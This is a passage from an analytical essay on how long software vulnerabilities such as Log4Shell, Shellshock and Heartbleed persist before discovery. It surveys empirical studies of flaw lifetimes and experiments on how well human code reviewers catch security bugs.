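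In his formal request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, Ko asked for the lookups "in the configuration", the settings file that a program's administrators write and strangers can't normally edit. But Log4j also carried out lookups in the messages it logged, and the new type worked there too. *Log4shell*, an academic paper on the flaw, calls Ko's feature the root cause. That seems a bit unfair, because the attack depended just as much on Log4j interpreting messages, which Ko hadn't asked for.

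Some users were annoyed to find that Log4j was interpreting their messages. One of them used Apache Camel, which marks dates in file names in a similar way. When Camel logged such a name, Log4j tried to convert it and produced an error. In Apache's *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, this user asked for a way to turn off every kind of lookup, and apparently wanted them off by default. The developers classed the request as an improvement and added an option in version 2.7. Another user later asked for a single switch, to avoid setting the option in many places.

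These people had seen the dangerous behaviour and described it accurately years before anyone reported a vulnerability. According to Raymond, this is how open source should work. But they were dealing with a compatibility problem, and the solution they got addressed only that.

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation a description of the vulnerability, a pointer to the code and a working demonstration. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructs what happened next. It was the first investigation by the board, a new US government panel of officials and industry experts.

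Log4j's developers worked on the fix in public, as usual. They proposed the first changes on 29 November and released a trial version containing the fix on 6 December. Three days later BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, used the messaging service WeChat to post a partly blacked-out picture of an attack. The board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but couldn't confirm it. The foundation rushed out the official release on 10 December. Within days Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

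One company saw activity on 1 and 2 December that looked like somebody testing Chen's demonstration. The board, which had access to classified information, found no other sign that anyone had used the flaw before 9 December, although a careful attacker could still have escaped notice. Nobody has published as thorough a search for early use of Heartbleed.

As with Bash, publicity led to further discoveries. Before the end of December the developers had fixed three more vulnerabilities in version 2 of Log4j and removed message lookups altogether. In Apache's *Message lookups should be disabled by default*, a developer had already called the feature confusing and reported that a search of public code and programmers' forums found nobody using it.

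The flaw's code lifetime was about eight years and five months, roughly double the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated.

### Why nobody joined the pieces sooner

Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh of Hewlett Packard Enterprise had already presented the attack on JNDI in August 2016 at Black Hat, a large security conference. In their paper, *A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land*, they showed that anyone who controls the name in a JNDI lookup can make the server run code, and they advised programmers never to use untrusted text there. The trade press covered the talk, for example in eWeek's *HPE Warns of JNDI Java Injection Flaws* (2016).

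Muñoz and Mirosh also reported a related weakness to several organisations, including Apache. Apache's directory software project withdrew an affected component within two weeks. One part of the foundation that hosts Log4j had therefore dealt with a closely related problem five years before Log4Shell.

From 2016 on, security researchers knew that JNDI lookups on untrusted text were dangerous, and some Log4j users knew that Log4j performed lookups on logged text. Apparently nobody connected these facts before Chen, or nobody who did reported the vulnerability.

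One likely reason is that researchers hunting for JNDI flaws had little cause to examine a logging library. After the disclosure, LWN, a news site for Linux developers, observed that people expect a logger to write down what it receives. Muñoz and Mirosh's examples were mostly in software for logins and directories, where lookups are expected. They also suggested that testers try JNDI addresses as input to web applications, but Log4j reacts only to text in its own lookup notation, so a tester who entered a plain address would probably have seen no effect.

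It was also unclear who was responsible for checking the text being logged. A programmer using Log4j could assume that it would handle any text safely, while Log4j's developers could assume that the programmer had already checked it. JFrog's *How to prevent the next Log4j style zero day vulnerability*, from a company that sells security tools, argues that before the discovery it was not obvious that logging functions would receive users' text, or that JNDI attacks were a major concern. The claim about JNDI is plausible, since a conference talk reaches few programmers. The claim about users' text is harder to accept, because a record of failed logins is bound to contain what strangers typed.

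Static analysis, which Muñoz and Mirosh recommended, might have found the flaw. But a tool that examines Log4j by itself doesn't treat messages as possibly coming from an attacker unless someone sets it to. Muñoz later gave a talk titled "Rise of captain hindsight" on how CodeQL, a free analysis tool, could have found Log4Shell. OWASP's announcement of the talk, *Finding log4shell with CodeQL*, explains that CodeQL's settings for developers minimize false alarms, while researchers can choose settings that report more doubtful cases. Coverity's engineers had been in much the same position with Heartbleed.

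The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have caught the problem in 2013, when Ko submitted his code. But it found that the volunteers running Log4j didn't have the resources for such a review. Log4j's developers told the board that automated security testing would have missed the flaw and that an extensive audit might have found it.

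This judgement benefits from hindsight. In 2013 the Black Hat talk was still three years away, so the reviewer would have needed rather unusual knowledge. The board's more useful finding may be that Apache already had an established process with clear roles for vetting, testing and approving new code. Someone did review and approve the feature.

### What a reviewer would have had to ask

Checking whether code does what its author intended can catch a slip like Heartbleed, because a reviewer could compare OpenSSL's heartbeat code with the published standard and see that the code broke it. With Log4Shell, even a very careful reviewer who checked only the author's intent would have approved Ko's patch, because it did what he had requested and no single line was wrong.

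Shellshock fits this description less well. Fox surely didn't intend Bash to run commands placed after a function, so a tester in 1989 could have reported that as a bug. InfoQ (2014) called the whole mechanism "a feature (not a bug?)". But Ramey's first fix removed just the unintended behavior, and outsiders could still reach the parser. The feature remained dangerous as long as Bash looked for functions in variables that outsiders could set.

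To object to either feature, a reviewer had to ask who could supply the text and what was the worst they could make it do, which engineers call threat modelling. For Log4j, the answer was already alarming in 2013. Zalewski argued that Bash's developers had also skipped this step, adding function import without considering that the variables might hold untrusted text. That seems harsh for 1989, when hardly anyone but the user could supply the text and a reviewer who asked would have been right to approve the code. Within a few years, web servers had changed who could supply the text. But projects review code when somebody changes it, and because the change was outside Bash, nothing prompted anyone to re-examine an old, working part of it.

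Few people used the heartbeat, function import or message lookups, but all three were on by default. Zalewski suggested removing features that don't catch on. Wheeler thought this worth pursuing but hard to do, because somebody usually depends on them. Weimer searched Debian's software and found some scripts that used function import, mostly for testing. The 27 September fix kept function import and only tightened the rules for function names, but it still broke some programs.

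FreeBSD and NetBSD, two other operating systems, kept function import but turned it off by default. The same approach would have protected most users from all three flaws, with little inconvenience to the few who wanted the features.

### Vulnerable copies after the fix

People can keep running a faulty version for years after a fix is released. The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer", which would mean into the 2030s.

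Log4j is hard to get rid of because it usually comes inside other software. A hospital might buy a scheduling system that contains a reporting package that contains Log4j, and nobody at the hospital would know. Log4j's developers have no list of users to warn. Even Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, was surprised by where it turned up. According to GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, he went to help his son with a problem in Minecraft and found a warning about Log4j on the screen.

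Each supplier in such a chain has to update its own product before the customer is safe. One US government department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response, which is about sixteen years of work for one person. The board was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, though it warned that nobody collects reliable figures.

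The latest download figures come from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries. Its *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reported nearly 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, of which about 13%, or 40 million, still contained Log4Shell. The share was 40% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. It stopped falling after 2024, so the board's estimate of a decade looks reasonable so far.

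Sonatype sells tools that help companies avoid vulnerable libraries, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but it is counting downloads from its own store. The more serious problem is that people misread the numbers. A company's automated systems may download the same old file many times a day, and some downloads never go into a working product. SC Media's *Widespread Log4Shell compromise lingers, report finds* mistakenly described the 40 million downloads as 40 million vulnerable "instances".

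Figures for software in use are less complete. Two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications that used Log4j and found the original flaw in 2.8% of them, according to ITPro's *Log4j*. In late 2024 another security company, Contrast Security, found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. The higher figure doesn't show that the problem grew, because the companies have different customers and Contrast's figure may include other Log4j flaws.

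Sonatype found that about 95% of the vulnerable components people downloaded, including but not limited to Log4j, already had a safer version. Many developers choose a version once and never revisit it, or don't know that a package they use includes an old copy of Log4j. Log4Shell is more dangerous to them now than it was while dormant, because anyone can look up how to exploit it. Contrast recorded more than 4,000 attempts to exploit it a month against some of the applications it monitored.

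## Eleven projects and 5,914 vulnerabilities, how long flaws last on average

Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for a little over two years, Log4Shell in Log4j for more than eight, and Shellshock in Bash for 25. Three cases are too few to show what is typical, but Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated lifetimes for 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects. The latest fixes in their data date from 2020, before AI systems found flaws in large numbers, so their results reflect what people found with code review, audits and conventional tools.

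### How they dated the flaws

The researchers chose eleven projects written mainly in C or C++, each with at least 100 CVE entries and records good enough to connect those entries to fixes. Of the projects' 11,959 CVE entries, they linked 5,914 to at least one fixing commit and dropped the rest because they found no fix. They matched entries to commits using CVE numbers in the commit messages or, where those were missing, links in the National Vulnerability Database, bug-tracker numbers, or lists that other people had compiled. Their dating method works only on C and C++ files, so they obtained lifetimes for 5,436 vulnerabilities.

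Finding the commit that introduced a flaw is harder. An earlier tool called VCCFinder finds the commits that last changed the lines around a fix, then picks the one that comes up most often. Its makers reported 96% accuracy, but when Alexopoulos and colleagues tried it on flaws with known origins, it was right about 40% of the time.

They got around this by giving up on finding the right commit. To calculate an average lifetime, they needed only a roughly correct date for each flaw. Their program works as follows:

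1. It takes a fix and looks up when somebody last changed each line that the fix removed.
2. It does the same for the lines just before and after most of the code that the fix added. This lets it date a flaw like Heartbleed, where the remedy was a missing check.
3. It averages the dates, giving more weight to a commit that more lines point to.

If two lines lead to a commit from 2012 and one leads to a commit from 2018, the program dates the flaw to 2014, though it may well be that nobody touched that code that year. But if its estimates are too early about as often as too late, the errors mostly cancel out over a large number of flaws.

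To check this, the researchers used 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced by hand: 885 from Linux, 226 from Chromium (the code base of Google's Chrome browser) and 60 from the Apache web server. Their true average lifetime was 1,248 days, which the program overestimated by 117 days. Individual errors were much larger, with a standard deviation of 932 days, so the estimate for any single flaw is nearly useless. With 95% confidence, the researchers put the margin of error at 395 days either way for an average over 20 flaws and 176 days for an average over 100. They decided never to report an average for fewer than 20.

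Those margins assume that the program is right on average, but it had a consistent error of 117 days, which a larger sample doesn't remove. The error also differed between projects, from 163 days too long for Linux to 38 days too short for Chromium, and the researchers had no hand-traced flaws from the other eight projects, including OpenSSL. Still, an error of a few months matters little when comparing projects that differ by years.

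### Two years in Chromium, almost nine in tcpdump

| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime (days) | Mean (years) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser | 758 | 2.1 | 585 |
| FFmpeg | Audio and video conversion | 1,092 | 3.0 | 846 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,339 | 3.7 | 1,082 |
| Linux | Core of an operating system | 1,733 | 4.7 | 1,364 |
| QEMU | Emulator that runs one computer inside another | 1,744 | 4.8 | 1,554 |
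| Wireshark | Network traffic viewer | 1,834 | 5.0 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 1,900 | 5.2 | 1,576 |
| PostgreSQL | Database | 2,337 | 6.4 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 2,602 | 7.1 | 2,509 |
| PHP | Programming language for websites | 2,872 | 7.9 | 2,676 |
| tcpdump | Network traffic recorder | 3,169 | 8.7 | 3,236 |
| All CVEs | | 1,501 | 4.1 | 1,078 |

The overall mean of 1,501 days mostly reflects Linux, Firefox and Chromium, which supplied about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities. When every project is weighted equally, the mean rises to 1,943 days, or 5.3 years.

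A flaw can't be older than the code it is in, and tcpdump is twenty years older than Chromium. This could explain part of the fourfold difference in the average lifetime of their flaws, though Chromium's developers, with Google's money behind them, may well find flaws faster too. The researchers warn against ranking projects by these figures. They suggest comparing the age of a project's flaws with the age of its code instead, but they haven't tested whether this works.

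### The exponential model

The lifetimes of all the vulnerabilities together closely follow an exponential distribution, as in radioactive decay. A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying this year regardless of its age. If flaws behave the same way, the share still in the code after time t is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean lifetime.

With a mean of 4.1 years, the discovery rate is 1 divided by 4.1, or about 0.24 a year. (Strictly, this is the rate at which developers fix flaws, which is nearly the same.) Out of 100 flaws that programmers introduce on the same day, the model predicts that:

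- 78 are still there after one year
- 50 are still there after 1,041 days, which is the half-life
- 30 are still there after five years
- 9 are still there after ten years

The rate of 0.24 removes only 22 flaws in the first year, because fewer are left to find as the year goes on.

The model is off by at most 2.5 percentage points at the nine points that Alexopoulos and colleagues list. It works well up to about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, which covers 98% of the flaws. Beyond that it predicts too many flaws, partly because a lot of the code hasn't existed for long enough. In Linux, the program can't trace any line further back than April 2005, when the current commit history begins. The model therefore can't be used to work out how unusual Shellshock's 25 years were.

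The exponential estimate does work for Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous flaw, which lasted 828 days. Given OpenSSL's mean of 2,602 days, the share of its flaws that last longer than Heartbleed is e^(−828/2,602), or roughly 73%.

The true share may be even higher. In an exponential distribution the median is 69% of the mean, but in OpenSSL it is 96%, which suggests that OpenSSL has fewer short-lived flaws than the model assumes. In all eleven projects, the median is at least 77% of the mean. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the model adequate for single projects, but that seems too favorable. The model may fit the combined data well partly because they mix projects where flaws are removed quickly with projects where they are removed slowly.

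If the model is right, ten years of use and scrutiny reduce the number of flaws in a piece of code, but those that remain are as easy to find as they ever were. The researchers describe their results as consistent with flaws being discovered in random order. The model therefore gives no reason to think that any particular remaining flaw is less likely to be found because the code is old, although people often treat old code as safe because it has been in use for so long.

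### Flaws that nobody has found

None of these figures covers flaws that are still dormant, so they can't show how many remain or how long those will last.

This could badly distort estimates of the discovery rate. Suppose a project has doubled in size every three years for decades, its new code always has the same density of flaws, and people find only 1% of the dormant ones each year. The average flaw will last 100 years. But most of the code is young, so most of the flaws people find are young too, and their average age is 4.1 years. A researcher who had only those flaws would calculate a discovery rate of 0.24 per year, 24 times the true rate of 0.01.

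Real projects don't keep growing that fast, so the example exaggerates. But most projects do grow, and growth lowers the measured lifetimes. The 0.24 figure is best read as an upper estimate, and the rate across all flaws is probably lower, perhaps much lower.

The number of flaws found each year doesn't show how many are left either. If searching were using up the supply, discoveries should become rarer. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery in a given piece of software over long periods. A constant rate could mean that the supply is large, or that people were searching harder as flaws became scarcer. OpenSSL's jump in CVEs in 2026 points to a large supply.

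Famous cases are also not a random sample, because most became famous for being severe, but this may not distort their ages much. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, compared severity scores with lifetimes for about 3,000 vulnerabilities and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.06). Flaws chosen for their severity should therefore have a fairly typical spread of ages, and Heartbleed's age was unremarkable. The flaws that journalists choose for their age, however, are not representative of how long flaws usually last.

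### Rising lifetimes

Among the vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, average lifetimes rose by about 43 days a year. Linux's rose faster, by 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020 for the flaws traced by hand. Lifetimes also clearly increased in Chromium and the Apache web server. They increased in QEMU, OpenSSL, PHP and PostgreSQL too, but those increases are based on fewer flaws. The other four projects had no particular trend.

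Longer lifetimes could be a good sign or a bad one. If developers remove flaws faster than they add them, they will gradually run out of new ones and turn to older ones, raising the average age of the flaws they fix. A Linux developer made this argument in 2010, when most of the security holes coming to light were "ancient vulnerabilities" that new static analysis tools had found. Alternatively, developers may be adding flaws at least as fast as they fix them, and the flaws are getting older only because the code is.

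Alexopoulos and colleagues lean towards the pessimistic reading. The distribution stayed exponential but stretched towards longer lifetimes. If developers were catching up, young flaws should make up a shrinking share of the total, and the shape of the distribution should change.

The researchers also measured the age of the code by checking when each line in a project was last changed, as of 1 July each year. In the four projects they plotted, code age and flaw age moved closely together. In Firefox, flaws got slightly younger, and so did the code. This supports the view that much of the increase in flaw age comes from ageing code rather than from people getting worse at finding flaws.

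The flaws were younger on average than the code around them, and in Chromium the gap was widening. This gives the researchers some hope that the oldest parts of a project may be maturing, so that people will eventually find few flaws in code beyond a certain age. They considered whether people may just not be looking there, but didn't believe that the search differs drastically between old code and even older code.

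The flaws from 1998 that AISLE found in OpenSSL are evidence against the hopeful interpretation, at least for that project. But Shi, Zou and colleagues concluded in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that both Firefox and the operating system OpenBSD had become less vulnerable over the years. Their data also run to 2020. They don't attribute the improvement to better programming, because they found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

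### What fuzzing did to lifetimes

Alexopoulos and colleagues examined whether fuzzing, a powerful new way of searching for flaws, changed how long vulnerabilities last. They expected average lifetimes to rise for a while as fuzzers cleared out old flaws, then fall considerably as fuzzers found new flaws soon after programmers introduced them. Fuzzers are best at finding memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of data, so the researchers compared the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities in Linux with those of all other Linux vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. Modern fuzzing became common around 2016, but they saw neither the rise nor the fall, and the two groups followed much the same trend.

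One explanation is that developers were still clearing out old flaws. Four of the five longest-lived hand-traced flaws were memory errors in Linux, each about 13 years old when developers fixed it around 2019. A fuzzer, syzkaller, had found two of them in the code for USB devices. A researcher had fuzzed that code in 2017 and reported a batch of flaws, then returned to it in 2019 and found another batch. A different team later built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found more. Fuzzing a piece of code once doesn't find every flaw, because a better fuzzer can reach parts that the last one missed.

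Another explanation is that the data leave out fuzzing's successes. Most of the bugs that syzkaller finds never get a CVE number, in some cases because developers fix them before the next release. Bugs fixed that quickly have the shortest lifetimes, but without a CVE number they aren't counted and can't lower the average.

The result is therefore weak evidence that fuzzing did little. Average lifetime is a poor way to judge a new search method, including AI, in its early years, because a tool that finds many twenty-year-old flaws will raise the average while making the software safer.

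### Why other studies get different numbers

Estimates of a vulnerability's typical lifetime range from just over a year to almost six years. Much of the disagreement is about when that lifetime begins.

Li and Paxson collected vulnerabilities from 682 projects. For each fix, they looked up when the lines it changed or deleted had been written and took the most recent date, which gives the shortest plausible lifetime. The median lifetime was above 438 days in half of the projects. A third of the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years, and one, in the login software Kerberos, had lasted over 21. The method sometimes fails completely, and it made about 6.5% of the flaws appear less than ten days old, usually because somebody had recently edited nearby code for another reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested the method on flaws they had traced by hand and found that it underestimated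 lifetimes by 347 days on average.

Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied 3,663 vulnerabilities from 1,096 projects on GitHub and found that they lasted a median of 511 days and a mean of 948. They often traced a flaw to several commits and measured from the last one, when the flaw was complete, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues try to measure from the first.

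The average lifetime depends heavily on whether it is counted from the first commit that contributed to a flaw, when the flaw may still be incomplete, or from the last. About 61% of the flaws in Iannone's study had more than one contributing commit, and for those the gap between the first and the last averaged 1,520 days. Counting from the first would add about 930 days to the overall mean and bring it to nearly 1,900 days, twice the published figure. This estimate is rough because about a third of the commits the researchers checked had nothing to do with the flaw.

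Iannone and colleagues also tested an idea close to Linus's Law, that popular projects should get rid of their flaws sooner. They used GitHub stars to measure popularity and found only a weak correlation with how long flaws lasted. They sensibly drew no conclusion from it, since people can star a project without reading its code. Developers changed the affected files a median of nine times between the completion of a flaw and its fix, which may be more telling, because each time someone was working in the right file.

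The oldest of these studies is about OpenBSD, whose developers put unusual emphasis on secure coding. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) covers fifteen versions over seven and a half years. It found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the code when that period began. Because the study didn't look further back, it could only give a minimum for the median lifetime, which was 2.6 years.

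### Packages and the newer Linux figures

In a more recent study of ready-made software packages that programmers download, *Open Source, Open Threats?*, Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) measured the time from the first release with a flaw to the first release without it. The average ranged from 847 days for packages written in Rust to 1,473 days for those in Ruby. Rust only reached version 1.0 in 2015, so its packages have had little time to build up old flaws. Across all the languages, the average lifetime rose from 1,056 days in 2017 to 1,956 in 2024, which the researchers take as a sign that security may be declining. As with Alexopoulos's projects, the lifetimes may be rising largely because the packages are getting older.

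In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) found that vulnerabilities lasted much longer in npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The median time from the first vulnerable release was 59 months to a fix and 71 months to the vulnerability's publication. In 83% of cases the fix came out before publication, typically by a few weeks, so for most of those six years the flaw was probably dormant rather than known but unfixed.

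The npm figures are probably on the high side, for two reasons. First, the researchers collected vulnerabilities by checking the dependencies of about a million current packages. They counted a flaw only if at least one of those packages still relied on an affected version, which favours flaws that persisted through many versions. Second, public notices often list every version before the fix as vulnerable, even though nobody has checked the oldest ones.

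*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,464 Linux CVEs from after February 2024, when the project began to assign its own CVE numbers. The median lifetime was 1,976 days, or 5.4 years, and 89% of the fixes came more than a year after the flaw was introduced. Alexopoulos and colleagues had found a median of 1,364 days for Linux, so lifetimes seem to have grown a lot.

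But the two figures aren't comparable. Linux's developers now give a CVE number to almost any fix for a weakness, whether or not anyone could exploit the weakness. Przymus and colleagues also counted each flaw once for every long-term version of Linux that contained it. A flaw from 2010 is in all six versions they studied, while a flaw from 2024 may be in only one, so older flaws count more heavily.

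The same problem affects their finding that flaws in older versions take longer to fix, with medians of 2,677 days for version 5.4 and 1,112 days for 6.12. They conclude that developers fix newer versions sooner, which may be true. But version 5.4 came out in 2019, so most flaws in it must date from before then and would look old even if developers repaired every version on the same day.

Like Li and Paxson, Przymus and colleagues found that severity scores had almost no bearing on how long a flaw lasted. This is unsurprising, since most of a flaw's lifetime passes before anyone knows it exists and can score it.

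### Which flaws last longest

Some kinds of flaw look much easier to find than others. In Li and Paxson's data, the median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary web form, and 781 days for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Iannone and colleagues also found that memory errors lasted longer than failures to check input, and suggested that good automatic tools for web flaws might explain the difference.

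Alexopoulos and colleagues initially saw similar differences between kinds of flaw, but within Linux, Firefox and Chromium separately, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, although Firefox's came fairly close to statistical significance. Basic coding errors such as infinite loops had the longest average lifetime of any kind overall, at 1,761 days, but the shortest in Firefox, at 715. The overall figure reflected which projects had most of these errors, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The same effect could explain the short lifetimes for SQL injection, which occurs mostly in web applications. If web applications have younger code than C programs, their flaws will be younger too, however hard they are to find. Li and Paxson found that their result held when every project counted equally, but that check doesn't compare different kinds of flaw within the same project.

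A much larger collection of Linux bugs points to the opposite conclusion. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 of them, using the tag that Linux developers add to a fix to identify the commit that caused the problem. According to Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, race conditions lasted over twice as long as other bugs. These errors appear only when two parts of a program run in a particular order, so they may show up once in a million runs. In Alexopoulos's Linux data, race conditions also had the longest average lifetime, but by a small margin.

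Qu's figures cover bugs of every kind, which makes them a useful comparison for the vulnerability figures. The title of her second article calls the bugs vulnerabilities, but most bugs are not vulnerabilities, as It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* cautions. The average bug lasted 2.1 years, less than half the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for vulnerabilities in Linux. The median was only 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*. Developers found 86.5% of the bugs within five years.

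Half of the bugs were gone within months, but some lasted much longer, up to 20.7 years. A constant discovery rate doesn't fit these numbers, since with a mean of 2.1 years it would give a median of about a year and a half. The pattern is what one would expect if normal use quickly exposes some bugs and rarely exposes the others. Bugs also lasted longer in parts of Linux that fewer people use, averaging 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN bus, a network found mainly in vehicles.

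The gap between bugs and vulnerabilities fits Schneier's argument that ordinary use is a poor test of security. But part of the gap probably arises because flaws that developers catch before the next release often never get a CVE number. The quickest repairs therefore count towards Qu's average but not towards the average for vulnerabilities.

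## Experiments on how many flaws human reviewers catch

How long a flaw lasts in a real project depends on how many people read the code and how good they are at spotting flaws. Project records rarely separate these two factors, but in an experiment, researchers know which flaws are in the code and who has read it.

For an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may differ partly in how readily they report anything suspicious. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes these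 reviewers' effectiveness as relatively low.

These developers knew they were looking for security flaws. But in ordinary code review, people also check whether the code works and whether others can understand it, and they may not think about security at all.

### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

For their experiment, Braz and colleagues recruited 146 people online, most of them software professionals. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays, and the instructions didn't mention security. Eighty people got a version that was open to SQL injection. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Both versions failed to check input properly, and the reviewers could see all the code they needed to spot the mistake.

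Of the 80 people, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. SQL injection is a textbook example, and many who caught it said it was common or they had seen it before. Reviewers had to think of the attack themselves to catch the unchecked number.

The researchers then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let people who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked number. Of the 66, 45 never found the unchecked number, even though they knew there was a vulnerability. Several mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

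### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Real reviewers aren't warned that the code contains a vulnerability. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tried a milder prompt, telling some reviewers only that the researchers were interested in security issues. They split 150 people into four groups, who all reviewed the same 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It protected passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered broken, and after a database error it could write a user's unencrypted password to a log.

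| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems greatly improved detection. Counting both flaws together, prompted reviewers had a detection rate of 54%, about four and a half times the 12% rate of the others. Braz and colleagues write that prompted reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists added no measurable benefit, although both included items that pointed to the two flaws.

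Many of the unprompted reviewers said they had been concentrating on other things or didn't know enough about security. A few thought it wasn't their job, and one assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". The only one who caught the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of mistake.

Everyday review probably resembles the unprompted group more. The 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues cites a study of Chromium in which about 1% of reviewers' comments concerned possible security flaws, though most changes probably had no such flaw.

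People also review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. People spent longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults but did not measure how many people found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who took longer were more likely to spot the logged password.

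AI models also catch flaws in review that they don't avoid when writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to check their own vulnerable code for security recognised 70 of 89 pieces as vulnerable.

### Ten reviewers instead of one

Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, which is close to the 21% who noticed MD5 without a prompt. If ten reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 89%, which is the reasoning behind "enough eyeballs".

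Suppose instead that reviewers catch 20% of flaws because everyone recognises the same fifth of them and nobody recognises the rest. A single reviewer does as well as before, but adding nine more, or even ten thousand, catches no further flaws.

If the unprompted reviewers in the 2022 experiment had erred independently, there would have been a 91% chance that at least one of ten noticed MD5, but only a 26% chance that at least one noticed the logged password. A single reviewer prompted to think about security had a 46% chance of noticing the password, which is higher than the chance for ten unprompted reviewers combined. The 26% is very uncertain because only one of the 33 unprompted reviewers noticed the password.

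Assuming independence is also optimistic for a real project. The volunteers in these experiments came from many workplaces, while a project's reviewers often learn from the same documentation and from each other. Even outside experts can have the same gap in their knowledge. Neither Zalewski nor Wheeler, for example, had known that Bash could import functions. Reviewers may also become less careful as their number grows, if each expects someone else to check security.

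A project can catch more flaws by adding similar reviewers if their mistakes are mostly independent, but if reviewers mostly miss the same flaws, it needs someone who knows different things, like the bank employee.

### Files that many developers changed

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested Linus's Law on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, an operating system for businesses. They compared how developers had worked on each file with the vulnerabilities that people later found. If many eyes prevent flaws, files that many developers had worked on should have had fewer vulnerabilities. In fact they had more. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have one, according to the summary by Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*

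Meneely's 2011 thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, extended the analysis to vulnerabilities reported up to February 2010. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% had a known vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the rest. But the percentages imply that only about 60 of more than 10,000 files had that many developers, and these accounted for less than a tenth of all the vulnerable files.

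The thesis found the same tendency in PHP and Wireshark. According to slides by Williams (2020), files in all three projects were four times as likely to have a vulnerability if six or more developers had changed them. Williams noted that this is "not quite what Linus' Law says".

One possible reason is "too many cooks in the kitchen", where developers make changes without coordinating. But the vulnerable files in Linux had also been changed more often. They averaged 14 commits, compared with 4 for the others, and every commit is another chance to introduce a flaw.

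These data are also weak evidence against Linus's Law, because Meneely could count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found. The law predicts that people will find more of a file's flaws when more of them look at it, which would make a busy file appear more vulnerable than a neglected one. Also, the people counted in the study were those who had changed a file, and some of them may have read only the few lines they needed.

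A 2014 study of Chromium by Meneely and seven colleagues is more relevant because it counted reviewers. It covered about 159,000 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release, according to its abstract. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Perhaps developers ask for extra reviewers when a change looks risky, which would produce this result even if every reviewer helped.

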